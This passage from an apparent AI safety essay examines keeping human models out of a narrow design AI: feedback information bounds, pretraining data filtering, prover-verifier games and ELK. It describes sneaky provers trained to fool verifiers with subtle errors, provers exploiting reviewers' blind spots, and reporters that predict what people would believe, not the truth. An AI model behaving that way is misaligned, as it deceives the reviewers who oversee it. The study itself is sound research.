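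Developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate reviewers' verdicts, and then use it to score millions more outputs. Those scores cannot contain more information about the reviewers than the original verdicts did. However, the reward model may add other information about people if its developers built it from a general language model.

Researchers who study the efficiency of training have used the same kind of bound. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its successful attempts. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) equate the useful information in this training with the entropy of the rewards, which is at most one bit for each right-or-wrong result. In *LoRA Without Regret*, Thinking Machines Lab trained models on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so the rewards provided at most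 about 320,000 bits. These rewards came from an automatic comparison with the known answer, so they carried almost no information about people.

Written comments can carry much more information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses a figure of about 3 bits per token of text. As a rough check, it cites GPT-4's storage capacity of about 3 bits per token of training data. At that rate, a 50-token comment, or two ordinary sentences, holds about 150 bits.

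| Feedback on 10,000 outputs | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 99% accepted | 808 bits |
| Accept or reject, 50% accepted | 10,000 bits |
| Right or wrong for each of 20 steps | 200,000 bits |
| Written comment of 50 tokens | about 1,500,000 bits |

The last figure is a high estimate, because reviewers repeat themselves and mostly write about the work. "The drawing omits weld B" mainly describes the drawing, though it also shows that this reviewer looks at welds. A designer would receive all 1.5 million bits only if its developers trained it on the text of the comments. If they turned each comment into a single mark out of ten, each mark could carry at most about 3.3 bits.

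By the same arithmetic, if people describe each of the 10,000 tasks in 200 tokens of ordinary prose, the descriptions hold about 6 million bits, four times as much as the comments. Most of that will be about pumps and walls. But if a developer restricts reviewers to accept or reject and lets customers write the task descriptions freely, the larger channel remains unrestricted.

### When a few bits are enough

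A limit of 808 bits rules out a detailed model of the reviewers, but a useful model can be much smaller. Suppose that designs in some field fail in 100 common ways. A list of whether reviewers usually catch each kind of failure takes only 100 bits, and it would show a designer which flaws reviewers usually miss. The verdicts could fill in parts of this list quickly. If reviewers passed 18 of 20 brackets that cracked under vibration but only 2 of 20 with undersized welds, those 40 verdicts would be enough to show that they tend to overlook weakness to vibration.

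A system that already holds detailed models of people needs still less, because it only has to select one. Picking one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so about 20 bits can pick out one type of reader from a million. In principle, 20 verdicts could supply those bits if acceptance and rejection were equally likely, or about 250 verdicts if 99% were acceptances. Real verdicts are noisy and overlap in what they reveal, so a real system would need more, but perhaps not very many more.

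Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, came close to demonstrating this. They assumed that people's tastes in a chatbot's answers vary along a few shared dimensions, and wrote the score that person i gives to an answer y to a question x as

rᵢ(x, y) = λᵢ¹φ¹(x, y) + λᵢ²φ²(x, y) + … + λᵢᴶφᴶ(x, y).

The functions φ are the shared dimensions, which the system learns from many people's choices between pairs of answers. The weights λᵢ measure how much person i cares about each dimension. Once the system has learned the dimensions, it has only a handful of weights to estimate for a new person, and 10 to 20 choices are enough. In a test, real users preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's ordinary ones 67% of the time.

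Ten either-or choices carry at most 10 bits, so nearly all of the system's information about a new user had come from other people. The method chose each question to reduce its greatest remaining uncertainty, an advantage that a designer under review would normally lack. It also predicted which answers people liked, which is easier than predicting what a structural engineer will overlook. Still, reviewers in one profession have similar training and use similar checklists, so they too may well differ along only a few dimensions.

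A similarly small adjustment in training can change what a system does. Morris and colleagues took a language model with about 7.6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, and trained only 13 new ones, which altered how it used the rest. The new parameters occupied 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training them with rewards raised the model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while training them on worked solutions raised it only to 83%. The researchers attribute the gap to the large amount of irrelevant detail in worked solutions, which a reward leaves out.

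Finding those 208 bits took 90,000 verdicts, because the model attempted each of the 7,500 training problems four times in each of three passes. The result also came from only one family of models, Qwen, whose earlier training may have included similar problems. That would make it weaker evidence of learning to reason, but a better example of selection, in which a small signal brings out something the system already had.

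*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that calls itself speculative, argues that a reward provides far fewer bits of information than predicting every word of a text, but that all of them are relevant to the task, while most of those from prediction are not. A few bits are enough when the model can already do something close to the desired behaviour, but not nearly enough to teach it a language from scratch. Earlier game-playing systems that had to learn everything from rewards needed enormous amounts of practice.

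If this is right, two designers could learn very different things from identical verdicts. A designer that had never encountered people would have to infer what a reviewer is like from the verdicts alone, and would probably learn only what passes. One built on a language model could use the same verdicts to work out which of many familiar kinds of reader it had, and then infer other things about that reader, including habits that no verdict had touched on.

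### What a language model knows before review

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, uses far more text than a reviewer could write. According to Thinking Machines Lab, leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. At 3 bits per token, 10 trillion tokens hold about 30 trillion bits, 20 million times as much as the 10,000 written comments. Even if only 1% of the text revealed anything about people, that 1% would hold 200,000 times as much as the comments.

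How well a model can use all this is a separate question. Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to work out what others believe and want, and they often test it with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the person being tested has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. Language models answered such questions well without being trained to, which led to the claim that theory of mind had emerged in them spontaneously. Critics replied that the stories and their answers were in the training data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025), later work brought new tests and a more nuanced view, but it remains open whether high scores show that models have a general ability.

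A model that had only memorised where Sally looks in the Sally-Anne false-belief test would be no better at predicting what a bridge inspector will miss. A model might also make that prediction without a general theory of mind, because the engineering literature covers what inspectors miss in some detail. For a designer built on a language model, that literature is likely to matter more than performance on false-belief tests.

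A system that learns from the data of a single field may learn little about people from that data. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from protein sequences and laboratory measurements of protein structures. These data reflect people's judgments about which proteins were worth measuring, but they reveal almost nothing about what a biologist would accept as a good explanation. For such a system, reviewers' comments could easily be the main source of information about people, and Shah's tenfold increase becomes imaginable.

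Shah cited AlphaFold as proof that a system can do outstanding scientific work without modeling humans. But he would have bet against building a general scientific reasoner this way, because learning to reason from people is far easier than learning through something like evolution. Developers of a broad designer are therefore likely to start with human text, and the restriction would then depend on whether they can remove the information about people from it.

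### Filtering the training data

The best evidence on removing knowledge from human text comes from experiments on dangerous science. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents on biological topics that might help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical words, which removed about 8% of the pretraining collection. The milder one passed some of the flagged documents to a small model that checked whether they were really about the dangerous topics. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

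The filtered models did far worse than an unfiltered one on questions about those topics, sometimes no better than chance, and about as well on everything else. They were also substantially resistant to relearning the topics, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on them. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training.

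This suggests that reviewers' comments would not easily undo a good filter by giving a designer the broad understanding of people it had never had. The 10,000 written comments in the earlier example come to 500,000 tokens, one six-hundredth of what those models withstood. The comparison holds only if knowledge of people is as easy to remove as knowledge of viruses, and it doesn't cover short lists of blind spots, which take very little data to learn.

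Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical knowledge out of training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and compared dropping whole documents with dropping individual tokens. With token filtering, their largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Dropping whole documents reduced the effective computing power about thirtyfold. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because a powerful designer would be much larger than any of these models. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from medical examinations, but did no worse than unfiltered models on general science and only slightly worse on biology.

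The reason to filter token by token is that a model can learn from fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of the English pages its developers trained it on. Information about people is scattered through technical writing in the same way. An otherwise impersonal manual can include a sentence such as "beginners often confuse these two units", and a filter that dropped every document containing such a sentence might leave very little to learn engineering from.

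Nobody appears to have published an experiment that filters out text about people or their mental states. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) instead trains models on conversations generated from simulated mental states of users, so that the models take better account of the user. It tests separately whether a model can tell what someone believes and whether it acts sensibly on that, because a model may do the first but not the second.

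A filter for human models would need a definition that nobody has yet had to write. In a 2025 experiment on text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic was able to use a classifier to score each document as harmful or harmless. A proof that opens with "the reader may wonder why we need this lemma" is much harder to score. Deleting the phrase would remove no mathematics, but the choice of lemmas, the order of the steps and the amount of detail also reflect what the author expected readers to follow.

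O'Brien and colleagues give a further reason for doubt. Other researchers had disappointing results when they filtered out toxic text, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies that need no precise knowledge. Knowledge of people includes both. "Inspectors seldom test for vibration at this frequency" is a precise fact that a filter might remove. A feel for what sounds convincing probably comes from almost everything people write, so filtering may barely affect it.

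A model can also regain filtered knowledge as soon as someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about dangerous biology, each easy to answer from the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models performed well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a forbidden topic, made the models worse at using the summaries. But no combination of defences withstood further training together with access to the text.

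A designer could regain information about its reviewers in the same way, without any change to its parameters, if its instructions include last month's review comments or if it can search the company's email. It is unclear whether the designer could make much use of this information. The biology models had kept their general knowledge of biology and their ability to read, whereas a designer with no background knowledge of people might not infer what follows from "Maria always checks the welds first".

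O'Brien and colleagues think this helps developers who keep control of their models, because they could leave sensitive knowledge out of a model and supply it only to users they trust. Similarly, developers could give a narrow designer a written profile of its reader and withdraw it when the designer no longer needed it, which they cannot do with what a model has absorbed from trillions of words.

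## Training a solver, or a separate translator, to write checkable solutions

Reviewers' comments contain information about the reviewers. Developers can keep that information from a designer by having a weaker program review its solutions during training. They would train the designer to write solutions that this program can easily check, in the hope that people can too. People would then read only the finished work.

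### Prover-verifier games

In a prover-verifier game, a powerful program called the prover argues for an answer, and a weaker program called the verifier decides whether to accept it. The idea comes from the theory of interactive proofs, which studies how a checker with little computing power can safely get help from a much stronger program that it has no reason to trust. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted the idea to train neural networks. Training rewards the verifier for deciding correctly and the prover whenever the verifier accepts, so the prover helps the verifier when the right answer is yes and works against it when the right answer is no.

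A verifier is complete if some prover can always get it to accept when the answer is yes. It is sound if no prover can get it to accept when the answer is no. A verifier needs both properties, since it could be sound just by rejecting everything or complete just by accepting everything.

In one experiment, the networks had to decide whether a picture contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of a spot in the picture, and the verifier learned to look there. If the picture contained no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it. The verifier no longer had to search the whole picture, and the prover could not get it to accept a false claim by choosing the spot cleverly.

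The outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier commits to a strategy first. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits before it sees the problem, and the prover then responds as well as it can, every equilibrium strategy is complete and sound. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium with the verifier as leader. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any information in the prover's messages, so the prover does best by sending uninformative ones. Verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive, presumably because they had never needed to check anything. Human reviewers would be in the leader's position if they fixed their checks in advance and assumed that the designer would exploit any gap.

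### Checkability training

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models that solve school arithmetic problems. They call a prover checkable by a particular verifier if two conditions hold:

completeness: for every problem x, c(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1;

soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ of the same kind, if c(x, π′(x)) = 0 then v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Here π(x) is the prover's solution to x, c is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not, and v is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. Real language models only approximate this. In practice the verifier gives each solution a score, which the researchers call its convincingness.

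A single language model plays the prover in two roles, with different instructions for each. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that the verifier finds convincing. The verifier and the prover maximise these rewards:

R_V = −½ E[ℓ(v(h), c(h))] − ½ E[ℓ(v(s), c(s))];

R_P = ½ E[r(v(h), c(h))] + ½ E[r(v(s), 1 − c(s))].

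Here h and s are the helpful and sneaky solutions to a problem, and E is the average over problems. The penalty ℓ is zero only when the verifier's score matches the truth. The reward r is always higher for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it is higher for more convincing ones. The last term uses 1 − c(s) so that a wrong answer counts as fitting the sneaky role.

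Each round of training starts with fresh copies of both models. The researchers first train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones to the same problem, using solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds. They then train the prover against this verifier on a separate set of problems, assigning it the helpful or sneaky role at random. In the main experiment, this stage ends when the sneaky role's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful role's correct ones. The researchers add those wrong solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same tricks no longer earn high scores.

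The reward that worked best in practice differs from the formula. It is each attempt's score minus the average score of its batch, except that attempts at or below the average get −1. The table shows this reward for four made-up attempts at one problem.

| Attempt | Score relative to average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, very convincing | +2.5 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
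| Wrong, fairly convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct, unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, very unconvincing | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct but unconvincing attempt earns less than the wrong but fairly convincing one. Kirchner and colleagues chose this reward to put convincingness first. They also tried one that put correctness first, but with it the verifier did not grow steadily harder to fool. They suspect the two roles quickly developed recognisable styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the arithmetic.

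### Forty-five seconds per solution

To test whether this helped people, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct. The contractors had 45 seconds per solution and no scratch paper or calculator. The researchers excluded four who did no better than chance and collected about 16,000 judgements. Some solutions came from the original model, which had been lightly trained on mathematical text that included human-written proofs. Others came from a model rewarded only for correct answers, and the rest came from the model in its helpful role after each round of checkability training.

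Rewarding a model only for correct answers made it far more accurate but made its solutions hard to judge. They became longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as judging less optimised ones. After the last round of checkability training, people judged the helpful role's solutions about as accurately as the original model's.

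The checkable model was less accurate than one trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the two models' accuracy at 60% and 80%. OpenAI reports that checkability training improved accuracy half as much as training for correctness alone, which would put the original model at about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated the tax, because their prover had to solve each problem and present the solution in the same piece of writing.

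The sneaky role's errors became harder to find. In an early round, one solution to a problem about selling lemonade rambled about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later solution, to a problem about two flatmates splitting the cost of paint, was neatly worked but contained an arithmetic error. The flatmates had 1,150 square feet to paint, and each gallon covered 400. The solution gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, then rounded up to four gallons instead of three, which added $25 to each flatmate's share. Every step after the division followed correctly from it. When GPT-4 graded short portions of the sneaky solutions, the average grade rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, which is consistent with solutions that were sound except for a single flaw.

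People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as the rounds went on, but this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. It had only ten contractors, who had one minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice could have hidden a real decline in their accuracy or fatigue could have produced a false one. The main study contained no sneaky solutions, so its wrong solutions were the helpful role's honest mistakes. It is therefore good evidence that checkability training helps people catch honest mistakes, but the evidence about deliberate deception is much weaker.

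The size of the verifier also mattered. The main experiments used a verifier trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used to train the prover, and results were similar with verifiers up to about sixteen times larger. With a verifier trained with one ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover filled its solutions with repetitive nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover remained accurate, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool. The human judgements for this case also come from the pilot.

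Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused these failures. But they suspect that a very small verifier cannot check the work, and that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. The second suspicion is close to Kumar and Garrabrant's reason for avoiding human models, since a designer that can simulate its reviewers' mistakes is in the same position as such a prover.

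### What a prover can learn about people from a program

The rewards in this training involved no human judgement. The verifier learned from the correct answers to a partly synthetic set of problems. OpenAI considers it a significant advantage that the method relies less on people to demonstrate or judge legibility, because such help may not be available for superhuman systems. Using the method for a narrow designer would also keep reviewers' verdicts and comments out of its training.

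Information about people could still reach the models in other ways. Both had trained on human text before the game began. The prover was also told to explain each solution so that a user would understand it as well as possible, which encouraged it to use whatever it had already learned about users. Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with models that had no additional mathematical training and saw similar behaviour, so the human-written derivations were probably not essential, but those models were still influenced by the human text in their pretraining.

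There are two plausible explanations for why solutions that suit a small verifier also suit people. One is that short steps and written-out intermediate results reduce the work for any checker of limited ability, even one otherwise unlike people. The other is that a verifier trained on human text may share people's reading habits, so that the same phrasing helps both and both miss the same mistakes. If the first explanation accounts for most of the effect, a prover could learn to write legibly while learning very little about people. If the second does, the prover learns about human reading habits indirectly, through the verifier's scores.

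The difference matters because of the sneaky role. If errors that get past the small verifier also get past people, the prover has found blind spots that the two share without receiving any human verdicts. The earlier limits on how many bits reviewers' verdicts can carry would then not apply, because they count only the information that reviewers supply. The pilot study suggests that this happens, but it is too weak to settle the matter.

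Anil and colleagues' picture experiment offers some support for the first explanation. Their prover learned to send a coordinate because that saves the verifier a search, and it would save a person the same search. The task required no knowledge of people. But a person would need to be told that the message was a coordinate, and an argument about a bridge can't be reduced to a point in a picture. A more direct test would repeat checkability training with a verifier that had learned arithmetic from artificial data and had never seen ordinary prose. If people still found the resulting solutions easier to judge, shared reading habits could not be the reason.

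Another concern is that the training includes practice in deception. In the main experiment the same network played both roles, so the model that would explain designs to reviewers had also spent half its training writing convincing falsehoods. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) warn in the ethics statement of *Neural Interactive Proofs* that training a powerful prover to mislead a verifier could lead to the manipulation of people. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the sneaky role to a separate network and discarding that network after training. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to test their verifiers, so building them is at least practical.

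Kirchner and colleagues also tried removing the sneaky role and rewarding the prover only for being convincing. In each round, the prover eventually got fewer than one answer in five right. The verifier became somewhat harder to fool after training on the results, but there was no clear sign that people could judge the solutions any better. Training on human approval has the same structure, with people in the verifier's place.

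How far a verifier can be trusted also depends on the field. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) observes that a verifier trained on examples may judge solutions like those examples well but fail once someone edits solutions in response to its verdicts. If each problem has only a few approved proofs, a modest number of examples is enough to train a verifier that reliably rejects all faulty reasoning. Otherwise the number needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers. School arithmetic is close to the easy case because its solutions are fairly standard. A new kind of bridge has no short list of approved arguments, and nobody may know the correct answer when training begins.

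### How general the legibility tax is

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for the same conflict between accuracy and legibility, using other models in place of human readers. They collected about 84,000 pieces of written reasoning from 12 openly available models, showed gradually longer portions to two much smaller models, and measured how often these could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, with 81% of its answers correct, but came eleventh for helpfulness. There were large exceptions to this tendency, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which came third for accuracy, with 70%, and first for helpfulness.

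Some evidence also suggests that developers can avoid the tax. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They tested whether its reasoning was sufficient on its own by deleting the stated answer and asking another language model to work it out from the reasoning, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counted as sufficient if both attempts gave the same answer. Rewarding only correct results lowered this measure on 17 of the 40 kinds of puzzle. When they added rewards for sufficient reasoning and for reasoning that affected the model's answer, both qualities improved and accuracy matched that of ordinary training.

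If this holds more widely, developers may be able to make a designer both correct and legible. Yu and colleagues call their measure permissive, though, because reasoning can score well even when it omits necessary steps. The measure also tests whether a capable language model can recover the answer, which is easier than deciding whether a confidently worded argument is wrong. Adding such a reward would still train the solver to suit a reader, even if that reader is a program.

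### A frozen solver and a trained translator

Kirchner and colleagues proposed another way to avoid the tax. One model solves the problem by any method, and a second is trained to turn its rough work into a clear proof. They preferred this to training the first model to make its rough work legible, partly because that training might teach it to hide its intentions. Kim and Lee built a version of this. They trained a solver only to get correct answers, froze it so that later training could not change it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check.

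Kim and Lee call a translator faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness requires every solution to be correct, but Kim and Lee changed it to require only that the verifier accept the correct ones. A system can then be checkable even if it sometimes gets the answer wrong, as any real system will.

Their game has a faithful translator, a sneaky translator and a verifier. The sneaky translator sees the correct answer and must argue for a different one. The translators' combined reward is

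R_T = ½ E[r(v(τ), f(τ))] + ½ E[r(v(τ′), 1 − c(τ′))],

where τ and τ′ are the faithful and sneaky translations, and f is 1 if the translation keeps the solver's answer and 0 if it doesn't. The verifier's reward is the same as before. Kim and Lee proved that when the verifier commits to its strategy first, the game is at equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the translator and verifier together are complete and sound.

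When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to keep the wrong answer, and the formula still rewards it for being convincing. Kim and Lee's proof relies on this, and they acknowledge that both translators are then trying to trick the verifier. A perfectly sound verifier would reject both, but neither a trained verifier nor a human reviewer is perfectly sound.

The reward actually used in training weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it. When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator gets a flat −2 for any translation that scores at or below its group's average. Above the average, the reward falls as the translation becomes more convincing, but only to about −1.7, because each group contains four attempts and the method rescales their scores so that none can be more than about 1.7 above the average. Training therefore still favours translations that make a wrong answer look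 slightly more convincing than average.

Kim and Lee started the solver and the translators from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and used a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the verifier. They tested the results on 1,024 school arithmetic problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| The same solver with the translator | 56.9% |
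| Single prover trained to be both correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of 1,024 cases, so it added almost no legibility tax. The translator's prompt included the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so the high figure is not surprising.

The comparison with the single prover is less informative. Kim and Lee retrained this prover with different models and a somewhat different method from Kirchner and colleagues', and stopped after four rounds because the sneaky role could no longer catch up. The gap of nearly 35 points is therefore not another measurement of the 20-point tax. The single prover also had to write its solution for the verifier without first working the problem out. Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of its poor accuracy. If so, letting it work privately first might have narrowed the gap without a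 separate translator.

### What the translator can hide

This arrangement suits the restriction on a narrow designer because the solver receives no signal from readers. Its reward depends only on the answer, and its training ends before the verifier's begins. In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver started as a chat model and already had much knowledge of people. But developers could in principle use a solver with very little such knowledge and put the knowledge of readers in a separate translator that has no part in the design.

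Suppose a solver with no information about reviewers designs the pump bracket from the earlier example, and a translator writes the report. The solver doesn't know that engineers tend to overlook vibration, so it cannot have chosen the bracket's weak point for that reason. The translator cannot change the design, but it can leave out the line "steady load assumed". Separating the two protects reviewers from designs made to exploit their blind spots, but not from reports that do so. The translator could also make an ordinary mistake by the solver persuasive, when it might have been obvious in the solver's rough notes.

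One of Kim and Lee's samples shows how little their faithfulness measure covers. The problem is to find how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. Before training, the faithful translator calculated that today's figure was 126, added 42 and gave the correct answer of 168. After eight rounds, it wrote a much shorter version that calculated 126 and then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's version also calculated 126, but gave that as the answer.

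The faithful translation counts as a success because its answer matches the solver's, but it omits the only step that separates a right answer from a wrong one. A hurried reader might even prefer the sneaky version, whose answer follows directly from the line above it. This is one example, and Kim and Lee report that translations generally became shorter and better organised. They did no tests with people, so it is unknown whether people find the translations easier to judge. *CoTranslator* (2026), which rewrites one model's solutions so that other models can learn from them, includes a checklist for cases like this. It covers whether a rewritten solution derives its answer independently, and lists unsupported jumps among the shortcuts to look for.

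A stricter test of faithfulness would compare the reasoning as well as the answer. *VeryTrace* (2026) translates written reasoning into a formal language and has a language model grade, from 1 to 10, how well the translation captures the original, regardless of whether the original is correct. A reviewer needs this because a translator that fixed the solver's mistakes in the translation would hide them from her. But she then has to trust the grader, which may itself miss some kinds of translation errors.

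Developers could also do without a trained translator. In *Moxia* (2026), a system for mathematical problems, the part that displays explanations contains no model and can only describe steps the system recorded while solving the problem. Of 4,780 correct answers in a test, 4,770 came with such an explanation. In seven of the other cases, the system reported that no explanation was available. When a formula gives the answer in one step, the explanation is one line long. Such a display cannot flatter or mislead anyone, but it works only if the solver records its steps in a form that a simple program can print.

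The solver in Kim and Lee's experiment wrote out its reasoning in English, so the translator mainly had to tidy it. Most neural networks keep no such record. A network that turns a list of requirements directly into the shape of a turbine blade produces no written reasoning to translate. Its translator would have to work out why the shape is good, and might need to know nearly as much engineering as the solver. Developers would then have a second powerful system that understood both the design and its readers, which is the combination the restriction was meant to prevent.

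### Letting the reviewer ask

In the methods described so far, the prover sends a single message and the verifier judges it. Hammond and Adam-Day showed that this format has serious theoretical limits, and that Anil and colleagues' guarantee fails without restrictive assumptions about the strategies available to the two programs. They proposed letting the verifier ask questions over several turns. In one test, which involved no human participants, GPT-4o had to help the much smaller GPT-4o-mini decide whether a program met its description or contained a subtle bug. The formats that allowed questioning improved accuracy the most, by around 11% over a verifier trained alone.

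Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, made a fallible person the verifier. The reviewer makes a series of small checks, rejects the claim if any of them fails, and accepts it once enough have passed. They proved that the chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen limit whatever the prover does, even if it has unlimited computing power, and so even if it has a perfect human model. But the proof requires figures for how often each check could pass a false claim and how often the reviewer might carry out that check wrongly.

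One example is a claim that two large tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give a third, C. The reviewer picks a random column r of zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes far less work than multiplying A and B. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so a wrong table passes five such checks with a probability of at most 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Studying the reviewer does not help the prover guess r, because she picks it at random after seeing C.

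Now suppose she overlooks one mismatch in ten. A wrong table can then pass each check up to 55% of the time and all five up to about 5% of the time. If she also wrongly sees a mismatch in 2% of checks, she will reject a correct table about 10% of the time. With more checks, she would catch more wrong tables but also reject more correct ones, and she would get more tired.

A prover with a model of human behavior could raise the reviewer's error rate. If the model predicts that people comparing long numbers often skip the middle digits, for example, the prover could choose a wrong table whose mismatches usually appear there. If she overlooked 60% of mismatches instead of 10%, the wrong table could pass all five checks about a third of the time. The guarantee holds only if her assumed error rate already includes the mistakes such a prover could cause, and somebody would have to measure that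 rate with real people. Zhang and colleagues used language models in both roles in their simulations, so they provide no estimate of it.

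## When approval teaches a system to predict its reviewers

A prover can exploit a reviewer's habit of skipping the middle digits in two ways. It may use a model of people to predict the habit, or training may have favoured whatever tables she approved. Rewarding a system for its reviewers' approval can lead to either. Leaving human models out of a narrow designer prevents only the prediction.

### Honest answers and predicted answers

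Suppose the designer of the pump bracket also answers questions, and the engineer asks whether the bracket will last ten years. The designer could work this out from its own calculations about steel and vibration, then put the result into words she understands. Or it could predict what she would conclude from the drawings and tell her that. Christiano calls the second approach an instrumental policy, his term for answering in whatever way scores well in training. Both approaches give the same answers as long as she judges brackets correctly. But if she has overlooked a vibration that will crack the bracket in its third year, the honest answer is no, and a designer that predicts her conclusion will still say yes.

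*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) develops the distinction with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. A predictor takes camera images and a proposed series of actions by the building's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted scene looks good, and the AI searches for actions that lead to scenes they would approve. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the picture correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though the picture doesn't show it. The developers therefore add a reporter, a second output of the same network, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

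Christiano and his co-authors model the predictor and the person as different Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the person has one for where the diamond is. One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the person's variable to match. Another, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe. It would report a missing diamond as safe whenever the video would fool a person.

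Human labels cannot favour the direct translator. Suppose that people label 1,000 scenes and get 20 wrong. Training reduces disagreement with the labels, so it favours the simulator, which matches all of them, over the direct translator, which disagrees with the 20 wrong ones. The developers could discard every scene that people might have misjudged, but both reporters would then match all the remaining labels. Christiano and colleagues think it is not obvious which one training would then find. Only harder scenes would distinguish the two, and people cannot label those reliably.

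This argument shows that training could produce a simulator, but not how often it would, because the researchers were looking for a method with no conceivable counterexample. Simple repairs, such as rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, do not meet that standard. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that would defeat this repair by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary more without becoming more honest.

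Christiano also suggested using both a quick and a careful labelling process. In the simplest version, developers train a system on quick answers that they are confident are correct, then test it on harder questions where the careful process gives a different answer. A system that had learned to predict the quick labellers would repeat their mistakes, and the developers would start again. For the bracket, the quick process might be one engineer with ten minutes, and the careful one a team with a vibration table. The test would expose a designer that predicts the engineer, but not one that predicts the team, including whatever the team overlooks.

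### Hiding information about people

In 2021 Christiano considered whether developers could encourage honest answers by keeping a system from learning much about people or about its own training. This would hinder one route to the instrumental policy of predicting people's answers. If a system already has a model of people, reusing it to make those predictions may be easier than learning to translate its own knowledge into human terms, but a system with no information about people would have no such model to reuse.

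He doubted that developers could keep all such information out, because the things people make show how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them. A catalogue of bolts, for example, shows which differences between bolts engineers think worth naming. He thought moderate leaks might be harmless, but they would make him uncomfortable. A system with partial information might end up somewhere between answering honestly and predicting its reviewers.

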